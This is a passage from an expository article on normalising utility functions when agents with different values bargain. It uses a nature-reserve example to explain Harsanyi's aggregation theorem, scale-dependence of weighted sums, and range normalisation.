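# Normalising utility functions in bargaining between agents with different values

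## Utility, its arbitrary units, and the problem of choosing a compromise

In bargaining theory and social choice theory, normalising utility functions means putting different agents' preferences on a shared numerical scale. The need arises when agents who want different things must settle on one course of action. They might be co-owners of a piece of land, parties in a coalition, or trustees of a foundation who disagree about which causes matter. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. A common way to choose a compromise is to rescale every agent's utility function, for instance so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add up the rescaled numbers for each outcome and pick the outcome with the highest total.

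Two reasonable ways of rescaling utilities can lead to different outcomes for the same agents with the same preferences, so whoever chooses the scale influences the outcome. Economists, game theorists and moral philosophers have worked on this problem, mostly with tools from the 1940s and 1950s. They use "preference" broadly, so an agent may prefer an outcome because it brings in more money or because the agent thinks it morally better. Gustafsson, in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, notes that the standard theory of choice under uncertainty was developed for preferences but also applies to moral evaluation.

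### The reserve case

Ana and Ben jointly own a nature reserve and must agree on how to run it. Ana wants less animal suffering, including among wild animals. Ben wants untouched nature. Neither cares about the money the land could bring in.

They are considering four plans. Under plan P, Ana's favourite, wardens treat sick animals and control animal numbers across the whole reserve. Under plan S, Ben's favourite, the wardens stay out. Plans Q and R both combine some care for the animals with some wilderness, but Q is closer to what Ana wants and R is closer to what Ben wants. The owners could also sell the land to a developer (X) or lease the barns to an intensive farm (Y), though neither owner wants either option. If they fail to agree, the reserve carries on as it is.

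| Option | What happens | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | The reserve carries on as it is | 0 | 0 |
| P | Wardens intervene everywhere | 10 | -1 |
| Q | Mixed plan, closer to Ana's wishes | 8 | 5 |
| R | Mixed plan, closer to Ben's wishes | 4 | 8 |
| S | Wardens stay out | -1 | 10 |
| X | Sale to a developer | -1 | -40 |
| Y | Barns leased to an intensive farm | -40 | -1 |

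Each column has its own arbitrary unit, so we can't tell from Ana's 10 for plan P and Ben's 10 for plan S whether the two owners want their favourite plans equally badly.

### From choices between lotteries to numbers

Suppose Ana only ranks the options. She puts P first, followed by Q, R, no deal, S and X (tied), and Y. Any numbers in that order represent her ranking, so nobody can tell from the ranking alone whether Q is nearly as good as P or barely better than R.

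John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, second edition 1947), got more information about an agent by considering its choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. In Gustafsson's example, sun and rain are equally likely, so leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with equal chances of getting wet and staying dry, while taking it means staying dry for sure.

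The mathematician John Nash restated their theory in a few lines in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the paper that founded modern bargaining theory. He assumed that an agent can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons are consistent, so that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A mixture of equally good things is exactly as good as each of them. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, replacing one part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good. For every agent who meets these conditions there is a utility function u under which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

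u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B)

To measure Ana's utilities, a questioner picks two reference options, say no deal and plan P, and assigns them 0 and 10. The questioner then offers Ana a choice between plan Q for sure and a lottery between P and no deal, and varies the probability of P until she has no preference. This happens at 80 per cent, so Q gets 0.8 × 10 = 8. For plan R it happens at 40 per cent, so R gets 4. For an option worse than no deal, Ana instead chooses between no deal for sure and a lottery between P and that option. She is indifferent when the lottery gives an 80 per cent chance of P and a 20 per cent chance of the intensive farm, so the farm gets −40, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0. Ben answers the same kind of question, with S in place of P. He is indifferent between Q for sure and an even chance of S or no deal, so his utility for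 Q is 5.

The assumption that some mixture of the best and worst options is always exactly as good as the option in between may not hold for moral preferences. If Ben refused any chance of a sale to a developer, however small and whatever he could win otherwise, no finite number could represent how bad he thinks the sale is. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper on compromise between agents who cannot communicate, that moral philosophers often discuss views that give one value absolute priority over another. A ranked list of utility functions can still describe such an agent, but under uncertainty the agent will usually act as if only the first function mattered. The Ben in the table is less strict and would accept up to a one-in-five chance of the sale if the lottery otherwise resulted in plan S.

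The numbers represent which risks an agent would accept to get which outcomes. They do not measure happiness or intensity of feeling.

### Why the zero and the unit are free

The questioner could have started from numbers other than 0 and 10. With 50 for no deal and 80 for plan P, Ana's answers would have given Q the number 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 and R the number 62. An adviser would recommend the same choices to Ana with either set of numbers. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Mathematicians call the step from u to au + b a positive affine transformation. The constant b moves the zero, and the factor a changes the size of the unit.

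Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. Suzuki's *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem* gives Celsius and Fahrenheit as examples of an interval scale, which is a scale whose zero and unit can both be chosen freely. To turn Celsius into Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second number is double the first only in Celsius, and "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales. Comparisons of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Similarly, the step from no deal to R matters to Ana as much as the step from R to Q, whether both steps measure 4, as on the first scale, or 12, as on the second.

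The comparison with temperature fails on the point that matters most for compromise, which is converting one scale into the other. Two thermometers with different scales measure the same thing, so anyone can put both in the same water and compare their readings to work out the conversion. Ana and Ben have no shared quantity that would allow this. The lottery questions compare Ana's outcomes with each other and Ben's outcomes with each other, so no answer from either of them connects the two columns of the table. Oesterheld gives the example of u, 100u and 0.01u, which all represent the same agent, with none being the natural choice. This is harmless for Ana alone, but the sum of her utility and Ben's depends on which function represents her, and her preferences do not determine which one to use.

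People compare each other's gains and losses in everyday life. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such comparisons have a factual basis and how far they extend, and Oesterheld describes them as highly controversial. They are most convincing when the people have similar bodies and circumstances. It is much less clear what would make it true that Ana's concern for animals is stronger than Ben's concern for wilderness, since neither stands to suffer or benefit personally.

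### What the two owners can reach

A feasible outcome is anything the agents could bring about together. For Ana and Ben, these are the seven rows of the table and all lotteries between them, where a single draw decides what happens to the reserve for both owners. If we plot each feasible outcome with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, a lottery between two options lies on the straight line between their points. Nash used this to show that the set of feasible points is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. He also observed that the graph has no fixed proportions, because using a different unit for either agent's utility stretches it along that agent's axis.

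An even coin toss between the two favourites, P and S, gives each owner an expected utility of 4.5. Both would prefer plan Q, which gives Ana 8 and Ben 5. The toss is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes that cannot be improved for one agent without making another worse off.

In the reserve case the frontier runs from P through Q and R to S, and the points between neighbouring plans are lotteries between those two plans. One can check this by following the exchange along the way:

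- From P to Q, Ana gives up 2 of her units and Ben gains 6 of his, or 3 for each unit she gives up.
- From Q to R, she gives up 4 and he gains 3, or 0.75 for each.
- From R to S, she gives up 5 and he gains 2, or 0.4 for each.

Each step lowers Ana's utility, and Ben gains less per unit of her loss than in the step before. The line therefore bulges outwards, and no mixture of other plans can beat Q or R. For example, the lottery between P and R that gives Ana 8, the same as plan Q, gives Ben 2, while Q gives him 5. Using a different unit for Ben would multiply all three rates by the same factor, so they would still fall from step to step and the same plans would still form the frontier. The frontier is therefore one of the few features of the picture that do not depend on the choice of scale.

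Options X and Y lie far from it. Both owners prefer no deal to either option, so any lottery with some chance of X or Y becomes better for both if no deal replaces that option. The sale and the lease stay in the table because the owners could still choose them.

If the agents fail to agree, they get the no-deal outcome, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. An agent's gain from a compromise is its utility from the compromise minus its utility from no deal. Because the table gives no deal a 0 in both columns, the entries for the other options are also the gains. Nash used the same convention and warned that fixing the zero at no deal removes the freedom to add a constant to an agent's utilities, but not the freedom to multiply them by a positive constant. What the agents should count as no deal can be disputed, but for Ana and Ben it is the reserve as it is now.

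Both owners gain on only part of the frontier. Plan P gives Ben −1, so he would be better off with no deal, and plan S likewise leaves Ana worse off than no deal. A lottery with a five-in-six chance of P and a one-in-six chance of Q gives Ben exactly 0 and Ana about 9.67. A lottery with a four-in-five chance of S and a one-in-five chance of R gives Ana exactly 0 and Ben 9.6. Everything on the frontier between those two lotteries, including plans Q and R, is better for both owners than no deal.

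The same points apply when each party controls its own resources, as in an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). Alice has 10 units to spend and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns: if one party spends x units on them, Bob's utility rises by the square root of 2x, and his total is the sum of what he gets from each party. If both spend only on their own goals, Alice ends with 10 and Bob with the square root of 10, about 3.16. If Alice instead spends 2 of her units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3 of his on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4. Both gain because the first units each party spends on Bob's goals achieve the most, and without a deal Alice spends none on them. The new outcome lies on the frontier, but so do many others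 that are better for both than no deal, which makes it difficult to choose among them.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

For a long time, the obvious way to choose an outcome was to add up everyone's utility, but by the middle of the twentieth century this had fallen into disrepute among economists. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, conceded that the naive version, which assumed that intuition can measure and compare utilities, had not survived the criticism of Pareto's followers. He then defended adding utilities on different grounds. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe how he based a theory of social welfare on von Neumann and Morgenstern's then-new account of lotteries in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955, and how long economists took to see the papers' importance.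 The 1955 paper contains the result now called the social aggregation theorem.

The theorem concerns a compromise ranking, that is, a ranking of all lotteries that the agents would use together to decide what to do. It has two premises. One is that the compromise ranking obeys the same lottery axioms as the ranking of a single rational agent, and so has a utility function of its own, u\*. The other is a condition of unanimity: if every agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, then so does the compromise ranking. Given both, there are weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, such that

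u\* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the agents' utility functions, and where one may as usual change the zero and the unit of u\* without changing the ranking.

The proof for Ana and Ben starts with two lotteries that are equally good for Ana and also equally good for Ben. Each is at least as good as the other for both owners, so by unanimity the compromise ranking must treat them as equal. Hence u\* depends only on the two owners' utilities. A coin toss between any two outcomes gives Ana the average of her two utilities and Ben the average of his. Since u\* also follows the lottery axioms, its value for the toss is the average of its values for the two outcomes. A function that preserves averages in this way has a flat, possibly tilted, graph over the feasible points, so it is a weighted sum of the two utilities plus a constant. If Ana's weight were negative, a change that helped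 her and left Ben's utility unchanged would lower u\*, which would violate unanimity. Her weight therefore cannot be negative, and the same argument applies to Ben's. Harsanyi's own 1955 proof contained an error, as Oesterheld notes, but several authors have since published correct ones.

Few people object to the unanimity condition. Treutlein calls it very plausible, and Oesterheld does not consider it an especially strong assumption. The requirement that a group's ranking obey the lottery axioms is easier to doubt. Someone who cares about fairness might think a coin toss between P and S is better than choosing either plan outright, because the toss gives both owners a chance. A weighted sum cannot rank the toss above both plans, because it values the toss at the average of their values, which is never higher than both. A defender of the axioms can reply that the toss will still end in P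 or S, and that a group that ranks the toss above both will want to toss again after the coin lands. Neither side has a decisive argument. Anyone who doubts that a group's ranking must obey the axioms can look for compromises that do not come from a weighted sum.

The theorem fixes the form of the compromise but leaves the weights open, as both Oesterheld and Treutlein stress. It even permits a weight of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, which reproduces Ana's own ranking and selects plan P. A stronger unanimity condition, under which a change that somebody welcomes and nobody minds must count as an improvement, rules out a weight of zero but still allows a ratio of a thousand to one. Requiring equal weights doesn't solve the problem either. Harsanyi favoured equal weights, but only after an observer had compared the agents with one another and expressed all the utilities in equal units. Without such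 a comparison, equal weights on the two columns of the table treat Ana and Ben equally only if her unit happens to be worth as much as his, and the lottery questions gave no information about that.

The weights matter because they determine which plan is chosen, and varying them can make any point on the frontier come out best. Requiring that both owners gain rules out the two ends of the frontier, including P and S. Along the remaining stretch, which includes Q and R, any move that benefits Ana hurts Ben. Ana prefers Q and Ben prefers R. Which point should they choose, and how could either of them justify it to the other?

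## How the choice of scale selects the outcome

An adviser who adds up the two columns of the table gets 13 for plan Q, 12 for plan R, and 9 each for plans P and S, and so recommends Q. Ben, who prefers R, points out that his utilities could just as well run up to 20 as to 10, because doubling every number in his column doesn't change his preferences. With Ben's column doubled, R gets 20, S gets 19, Q gets 18 and P gets 8, so the adviser now has to recommend R, even though both owners' preferences and the reserve are the same as before.

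The general argument behind this example has five steps:

1. An agent's preferences fix its utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so they leave the unit free.
2. Which outcome has the highest sum of utilities depends on the size of one agent's unit compared with another's.
3. A rule that fixes the units therefore also selects an outcome.
4. The agents' preferences do not determine which rule to use.
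5. Anyone who proposes a rule therefore has to defend it as a principle of compromise, with reasons why the agents should accept the outcomes it leads to.

Step 1 follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and steps 2 and 3 are arithmetic. Step 4 is the easiest to doubt, because some rules calculate the units from the preferences themselves.

### Which plan wins at which weight

Only the unit matters for a sum. If Ben added 100 to all his utilities, every option's total would rise by 100 and the same option would still come first. For two agents, the choice of scale therefore comes down to a single number, r, which is Ben's weight divided by Ana's. The score of an option is Ana's utility plus r times Ben's, both taken from the table:

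- P scores 10 − r
- Q scores 8 + 5r
- R scores 4 + 8r
- S scores −1 + 10r

| Value of r | Plan with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | P |
| Between 1/3 and 4/3 | Q |
| Between 4/3 and 5/2 | R |
| Above 5/2 | S |

The limits follow from the exchange rates along the Pareto frontier. Between P and Q, Ben gains 3 units for each one that Ana gives up, so the move raises the score if r is above 1/3. The rates of 0.75 between Q and R and 0.4 between R and S give the other two limits. The sale, the lease and no deal never win, because Q always scores more than 8, while no deal scores 0 and the other two score less than 0. Each of the four plans, though, has the highest sum under some correct way of writing down Ben's preferences.

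Disagreements about scale don't always affect the outcome. If one mediator proposes r = 0.5 and another proposes r = 1.2, both recommend Q, even though the second counts Ben's units more than twice as heavily. A much smaller disagreement, between 1.2 and 1.4, changes the plan. How far r can move without changing the recommendation depends on the available plans. If the owners had many plans between Q and R to choose from, each would be recommended over a narrower range of r, and on a smoothly curved frontier every change in r moves the outcome at least a little.

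A weighted sum never ranks a lottery above both of its plans, so a lottery is never the sole best choice under a weighted sum. An even coin toss between Q and R gives Ana 6 and Ben 6.5, and the owners might well like it as a compromise. But Q scores higher than the toss whenever r is below 4/3, and R does whenever r is above 4/3. At exactly 4/3, both plans and every lottery between them score 14⅔, so the adviser has no reason to recommend the toss over either plan.

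Oesterheld describes a similar difficulty in which several agents share strawberry and vanilla cake, and each agent's utility rises in proportion to the amount of each flavour it gets. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum of utilities is highest when all the strawberry cake goes to the agent whose weighted utility rises most per slice of strawberry, and likewise for vanilla. With three or more agents, at least one therefore gets nothing, except when two agents tie for a flavour. The sum is then the same however that flavour is divided between them.

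### Removing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi proposed making them equal, which is the same as leaving them out. Oesterheld objects that this is "merely passing the buck" from the weights to the scale of the utility functions. Doubling Ben's utilities and giving them a weight of 1 has the same effect as leaving them unchanged and giving them a weight of 2, so choosing a scale is equivalent to choosing weights.

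In the cake example, one agent likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and another likes both equally. If s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla, their utility functions could be 4s + v and s + v. Plain addition then gives all the strawberry to the strawberry lover, and any split of the vanilla gives the same total. But 400s + 100v and 0.04s + 0.01v represent the strawberry lover's preferences equally well. With the first, plain addition gives this agent all of both flavours, and with the second, it gives everything to the other agent.

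*Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that Harsanyi's weights are dimensional constants, meaning numbers with a unit attached, as in a price of 3 euros per kilogram. A shopkeeper who switches from pricing by the kilogram to pricing by the half-kilogram halves the price, and customers pay the same as before. Similarly, if Ben's numbers double, his weight should halve so that the compromise stays the same. The paper concludes that Harsanyi's weighted sum does not require any comparison of well-being between people. This seems right when someone has already chosen the weights, but it makes equal weights look stranger, because they are equal only as numbers, like prices of 3 euros per kilogram of flour and 3 euros per litre of milk.

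A rule that calculates the weights avoids Ben's trick from the start of this section, because if he doubles his column, the rule halves it again. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) mention several economists who worked with weighted sums of this kind, where the weights follow a specific normalisation and so depend on more than the individuals' names. The preferences now do determine r, which may seem to refute step 4.

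The owners' preferences determine r only once someone has picked a rule. Suppose a mediator decides that the step from no deal to an owner's favourite plan should count the same for both owners. That step is 10 for each of them, so r is 1 and they get plan Q. Another mediator starts from Q because it is the draft under discussion, and decides that the step from no deal to Q should count the same for both. That step is 8 for Ana and 5 for Ben, so r is 8/5 and they get plan R. Both mediators used only the owners' preferences and applied the same formula to each owner, and the table gives no basis for choosing between their rules. Range normalisation and variance normalisation are better-known rules of this type, and choosing either one needs a justification for the same reason.

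### What a theorem in social choice theory adds

Perhaps a cleverer method could avoid comparing the agents altogether. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this is impossible under certain conditions, by extending a famous theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the result. It concerns rules for ranking at least three options on the basis of each person's utility function. The rule must give the same ranking whenever someone rescales the functions by positive affine transformations, with a different factor for each person if they like. It must also meet five other conditions:

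- It works for every possible combination of utility functions.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it.
- It ranks any two options only by people's utilities for those two.
- It does not simply follow one person's strict preferences whatever the others want.

No rule meets all of these conditions. Plain addition meets the five in the list but fails the condition on rescaling, unless everyone's units are already comparable. Normalisation rules meet the rescaling condition but don't rank two options only by the utilities for those two. Under the favourite-plan rule, for instance, r depends partly on Ana's utility for P, and r determines whether Q or R ranks higher.

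Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that letting other options affect the ranking amounts to allowing some comparison between people, whether of their welfare or of something else. On this view, it is misleading to contrast comparing people with letting other options in as two separate ways out of the impossibility, as many social choice theorists now do. Baccelli takes no position on whether one should make such comparisons. The argument fits the two mediators well, because a rule that counts the step to each owner's favourite plan equally is a comparison between Ana and Ben, even though it contains no claim about how happy either of them is.

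### Why agents who act separately need the same weights

Ana and Ben have to agree on one plan for one reserve. Parties who each control their own resources might hope to avoid the dispute by each giving weight to the other's values on whatever scale they find reasonable. Treutlein proved that this usually wastes some of what they could have had.

His Theorem 6 assumes that an agent's total utility is the sum of what it gets from each party's actions. This excludes some values, such as wanting the Riemann hypothesis proved somewhere, an example from Oesterheld. A second proof is worth nothing to an agent with this value, so how much the agent gains from one party's work depends on what the others do. Under the theorem's assumption, the combined result is on the Pareto frontier if all agents maximise the same weighted sum, with positive weights. It is not on the Pareto frontier if two agents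 use different weights and the frontier of what each agent can contribute is smooth.

In the example of Alice and Bob, spending has diminishing returns only for Bob's goals. In the deal that gave Alice 11 and Bob 4, each spent 2 units on Bob's goals. Both would choose this amount if they gave Bob's utility twice the weight of Alice's.

Now suppose they use private scales. Alice gives Bob's utility the same weight as her own, while Bob gives his utility three times the weight of hers. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob's goals, which gives him a utility of 1, and Bob spends 4.5 units on his own goals, which gives him another 3. His total is 4, as before. Alice's is 9.5 + 0.5 = 10, one less than with a common scale and no more than she would have had without a deal.

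The loss arises because Bob would gain about 1 unit of utility per unit spent if Alice spent slightly more on his goals, while the last units he spends on himself bring him only about a third of that. Alice could therefore spend a little more on Bob's goals in exchange for Bob spending the same amount more on hers, which would make him better off and leave her as well off as before. When both use the same weights, Bob gains equally from an extra unit spent by either of them, so no such exchange is left.

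An agent who maximises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities chooses the point on its own frontier where the slope matches its weights. Agents with different weights choose points with different slopes, so they give up one person's utility for another's at different rates and could both gain by moving in opposite directions along their frontiers. If all agents use the same weights, each maximises its part of the same sum. The total is then as high as possible, so no agent can be made better off without making another worse off.

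When a frontier has corners, agents whose weights differ slightly can still reach an efficient result. Suppose Ana and Ben each run one of two identical reserves, and their utilities from the two add up. If Ana uses r = 0.5 and Ben uses r = 1.2, both choose plan Q and the result is efficient. If Ana uses r = 0.2 and Ben uses r = 3, she chooses P and he chooses S, which gives each of them 9 in total. Plan Q on both reserves would have given Ana 16 and Ben 10. Treutlein expects the theorem to hold to some degree for such frontiers.

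Oesterheld had earlier suspected, without a formal proof, that weights biased towards one's own values are always inefficient. He considers two agents in symmetrical situations who each choose between a benefit for themselves and a slightly larger one for the other. Suppose an agent can take 10 for itself or give the other 10.5, and each gives its own utility 10 per cent more weight. Each then values its own benefit at 11 and takes it, so both get 10 when both could have had 10.5.

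The theorem means that the agents cannot each set the scale privately, but it doesn't specify which common weights to use, so they need a principle that all of them can accept. Treutlein concludes that they should choose the outcome directly, based on the conditions a good compromise has to meet, and then derive the weights from it if they need them. His main reason is that a normalisation can select an outcome that leaves someone worse off than they would be with no deal. He showed this for variance normalisation and believes that similar problems may arise with every method that does not pick a point on the frontier directly, but he did not investigate this further.

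### Could something other than preference supply the unit?

Harsanyi accepted that preferences do not determine the unit of utility, but he thought that other facts could. Mongin (1994) distinguishes three arguments for utilitarianism in Harsanyi's work: the aggregation theorem, the impartial observer theorem of 1953, and a direct argument, without axioms, that comparisons between people have a factual basis.

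The impartial observer has to choose between ways of organising a society with an equal chance of becoming any of its members, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who follows the lottery axioms will rank the alternatives by the average of everyone's utility. To do this, the observer has to put the two columns of the table on a common scale by making comparisons that nobody asked Ana or Ben to make, such as whether it is better to be Ana under plan Q or Ben under plan R.

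Two observers can give the owners equal chances and still disagree about how Ana's units compare with Ben's. One may judge that moving from no deal to P is as big an improvement for Ana as moving from no deal to R is for Ben. Then 10 of her units equal 8 of his, r is 1.25, and plan Q has the highest average. The other may judge that Ana's improvement is only as big as Ben's from no deal to Q. Then 10 of her units equal 5 of his, r is 2, and plan R has the highest average. We need some way to tell which observer is right.

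Harsanyi's 1955 paper offers an answer for ordinary satisfactions. He argued that if two people behave alike in every respect we can observe, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. This is plausible for hunger or a toothache, but hard to apply to Ana and Ben. When the observer imagines being Ana, they might imagine how pleased she is to hear that fewer animals are suffering. But Ana doesn't want plan P for the sake of that pleasure, and would probably consider it irrelevant. The observer might instead ask how much relief for the animals matters compared with an untouched forest. But Ana and Ben disagree on that moral question, and the observer's answer would only add a third moral view.

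Measuring how strongly people feel has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether we can compare people's welfare depends on what welfare is. Comparisons are harder to justify if welfare consists of experiences, which only the person having them can access, than if it consists of getting what one wants or having certain objective goods. Hausman (1995), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, distinguishes how well off people are from how well the world matches their preferences. The two tend to go together for someone who mostly wants food, safety and company, but for Ana and Ben they can be completely unrelated. Ben may lie awake worrying about the forest while Ana, who is calmer, sleeps well and cares just as much about the animals. A scale based on distress would favour Ben because of his temperament. It also wouldn't work for a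 foundation or a political party, which may have firm values but has no feelings.

Money looks more promising because it is the same for everyone. Neither owner values money for its own sake, but both could spend it on their causes elsewhere. Suppose Ana gets one unit of utility from 1,000 euros spent on animals, and Ben gets one unit from 2,000 euros spent on land. In euros, r is 2 and plan R has the highest total. If the owners can pay each other, that higher total is a good reason to choose R over Q, because moving from Q to R costs Ana 4,000 euros' worth of utility and gives Ben 6,000 euros' worth, so he can compensate her and still gain.

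Any payment between 4,000 and 6,000 euros leaves both owners better off than Q without a payment, so they still have to find a compromise on the sum. If they cannot pay each other, the argument for the money scale no longer holds. The scale would then favour Ben only because his cause is more expensive to support elsewhere, and if the price of land halved, r would fall to 1 and the recommendation would change to Q. Treutlein makes a related argument about fairness, that splitting gains equally makes sense when there is a common currency with the same utility for both players, which agents with arbitrary values don't have.

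A more natural yardstick might be something that both owners value. Suppose both want to keep the village footpath open, which is worth 2 units to Ana and 1 to Ben. Treating the footpath as equally important to both gives r = 2 and plan R. But if both also want to save an old chapel, worth 1 unit to each, using the chapel instead gives r = 1 and plan Q. The results differ because Ana and Ben value the footpath and the chapel in different proportions, and neither is mistaken, so someone would have to decide which one to use.

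So the objection is strongest where the parties' own welfare is at stake, as when a hospital must decide which of two patients gets the only free bed. Even there, a common unit is not enough, because adding up welfare is a further moral principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took this principle for granted, whereas Harsanyi gave compelling arguments for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voting can plausibly do without interpersonal comparisons, but there is a case for using richer information when a planner evaluates people's welfare. A compromise between moral views seems closer to a vote, since Ana and Ben take part because they have a say in the decision, not because they will benefit from it.

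Rough comparisons may be possible, and they may be enough to settle the choice. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a middle way between theories that assume precise comparisons and theories that allow none and treat all efficient outcomes as equally desirable. Agreeing only that r lies between 0.5 and 1.2 would be enough for Ana and Ben to settle on plan Q, while a range of 1 to 2 would leave both Q and R open. For moral views, however, even a rough range needs a reason, and the candidates above do not supply one that both owners have to accept.

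### Weights as a result rather than a reason

A defender of normalisation can also reply that everyone chooses weights, and that people who normalise are at least open about it. Treutlein points out that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum. Someone who rejects all scaling rules and recommends plan Q on other grounds has therefore, in effect, set r between 1/3 and 4/3.

The mathematics is correct, but the implied exchange rate isn't the reason for the choice. Parents who buy birthday presents for two children with different tastes implicitly set an exchange rate between one child's delight and the other's. They would defend the presents by saying that each child got something they really wanted, not by citing that rate.

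Ana and Ben can likewise choose Q without discussing r, because it is the only one of the four plans that gives each owner at least half of what they would gain from their favourite plan. Ana gets 8 out of 10 and Ben gets 5 out of 10. If Ben doubled his column, he would get 10 out of 20, and the reason would still hold. The implied weights would change, but nobody had claimed that they measured anything. An adviser who starts from r = 1 has no other argument for Q, and Ben can ask why r isn't 1.5.

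The weights also contain less information than the outcome. Suppose the owners choose the even toss between Q and R because it gives them nearly equal shares, 60 per cent of Ana's largest gain from a single plan and 65 per cent of Ben's. The toss implies r = 4/3, but someone who knew only r could not tell that the owners had chosen the toss, because Q, R and every lottery between them have the same score.

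The demand for at least half also needs a defence, and a different demand might lead to a different plan. But the owners can discuss this demand, because Ana knows what plan Q would mean for the animals and Ben knows what it would mean for the forest. Neither seems able to form an opinion about r before finding out which plan it leads to. Someone who normalises might reply that there are direct reasons for certain weights, for instance that they give every party the same influence. That would be a proper defence, and the parties could weigh it against other principles of compromise.

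Weights have a practical advantage when there are many decisions to make. Oesterheld prefers a shared compromise utility function partly because it depends less on the details of each problem, so agents who cannot communicate can more easily work out what the others will do. The trustees of a foundation that approves hundreds of grants a year can't negotiate over each one. They may well want fixed weights, but they can choose them by comparing what different weights would achieve for each trustee over the whole year.

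## Range normalisation: worst outcome 0, best outcome 1

Range normalisation is the best-known rule for calculating the weights from the agents' own preferences. It puts each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1:

normalised utility = (utility − utility of the worst outcome) ÷ (utility of the best outcome − utility of the worst outcome)

The second bracket is the agent's range. Doubling Ben's column or adding 100 to it leaves the result unchanged, a property that economists call scale invariance. The normalised numbers can also be read as probabilities. If Ana's range covers only the four plans and no deal, plan Q gets (8 + 1) ÷ 11, or about 0.82. She is then indifferent between Q and a lottery with about an 82 per cent chance of P, her best option, and an 18 per cent chance of S, her worst.

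John Isbell proposed the rule in 1959, and Ted Lockhart later used a version of it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Relative utilitarianism is economists' name for adding up range-normalised utilities.

### Two options that nobody wants

Suppose the only outcomes the owners consider are the four plans and no deal. Ana's and Ben's utilities both run from −1 to 10, so each has a range of 11. Ben's relative weight r, which is Ana's range divided by his, is therefore 1, and plan Q wins. Then a developer offers to buy the land.

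| Options on the list | Ana's range | Ben's range | r | Winning plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plans and no deal | 11 | 11 | 1 | Q |
| The same, plus the sale (X) | 11 | 50 | 0.22 | P |
| The same, plus the farm lease (Y) | 50 | 11 | 4.55 | S |
| The same, plus both X and Y | 50 | 50 | 1 | Q |

The developer's letter changes the result because it widens the range of Ben's utilities. Before the letter, Ben gains 6/11, or 0.55, from the step from P to Q, and Ana loses 2/11, or 0.18. After it, Ben gains only 6/50, or 0.12, while Ana still loses 0.18. Ben's opinion of P and Q has not changed, and neither owner wants to sell.

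Ben does worse the more he dreads the sale. If he would accept up to a one-in-three chance of it to get plan S, his utility for the sale would be −20, r would be 0.37, and Q would still win. Because he accepts only one chance in five, his utility for it is −40 and he ends up with plan P, which he likes less than no deal. The owners also have a motive to collect offers they would never accept. For example, Ana benefits from the developer's letter, and Ben could get back to Q by finding a farmer who wants the barns.

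In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024), who defend the rule, describe a similar case in which the new option is one person's favourite. Everyone ranks the old options as before, but the group's ranking of two of them can reverse. Karni and Weymark call this "arguably an unsatisfactory feature" of relative utilitarianism.

### Hausman's argument that no other comparison is possible

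Most supporters of range normalisation have recommended it as fair, but Hausman, in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, thought that fairness was irrelevant. He took literally the view that utility represents only preference, so that an agent's utility records only how high the world stands in that agent's ranking. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has anything they want, and if both are at the top, each has everything they want, so in either case their preferences are equally satisfied. Anyone who thinks that Ben is worse off than Ana when both are at the bottom must be measuring something else, such as pain. The agents' answers to the lottery questions determine the utilities between the two ends. Hausman concluded that range normalisation is the only correct way to compare how well the world satisfies two agents' preferences, provided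 that their utilities have upper and lower limits.

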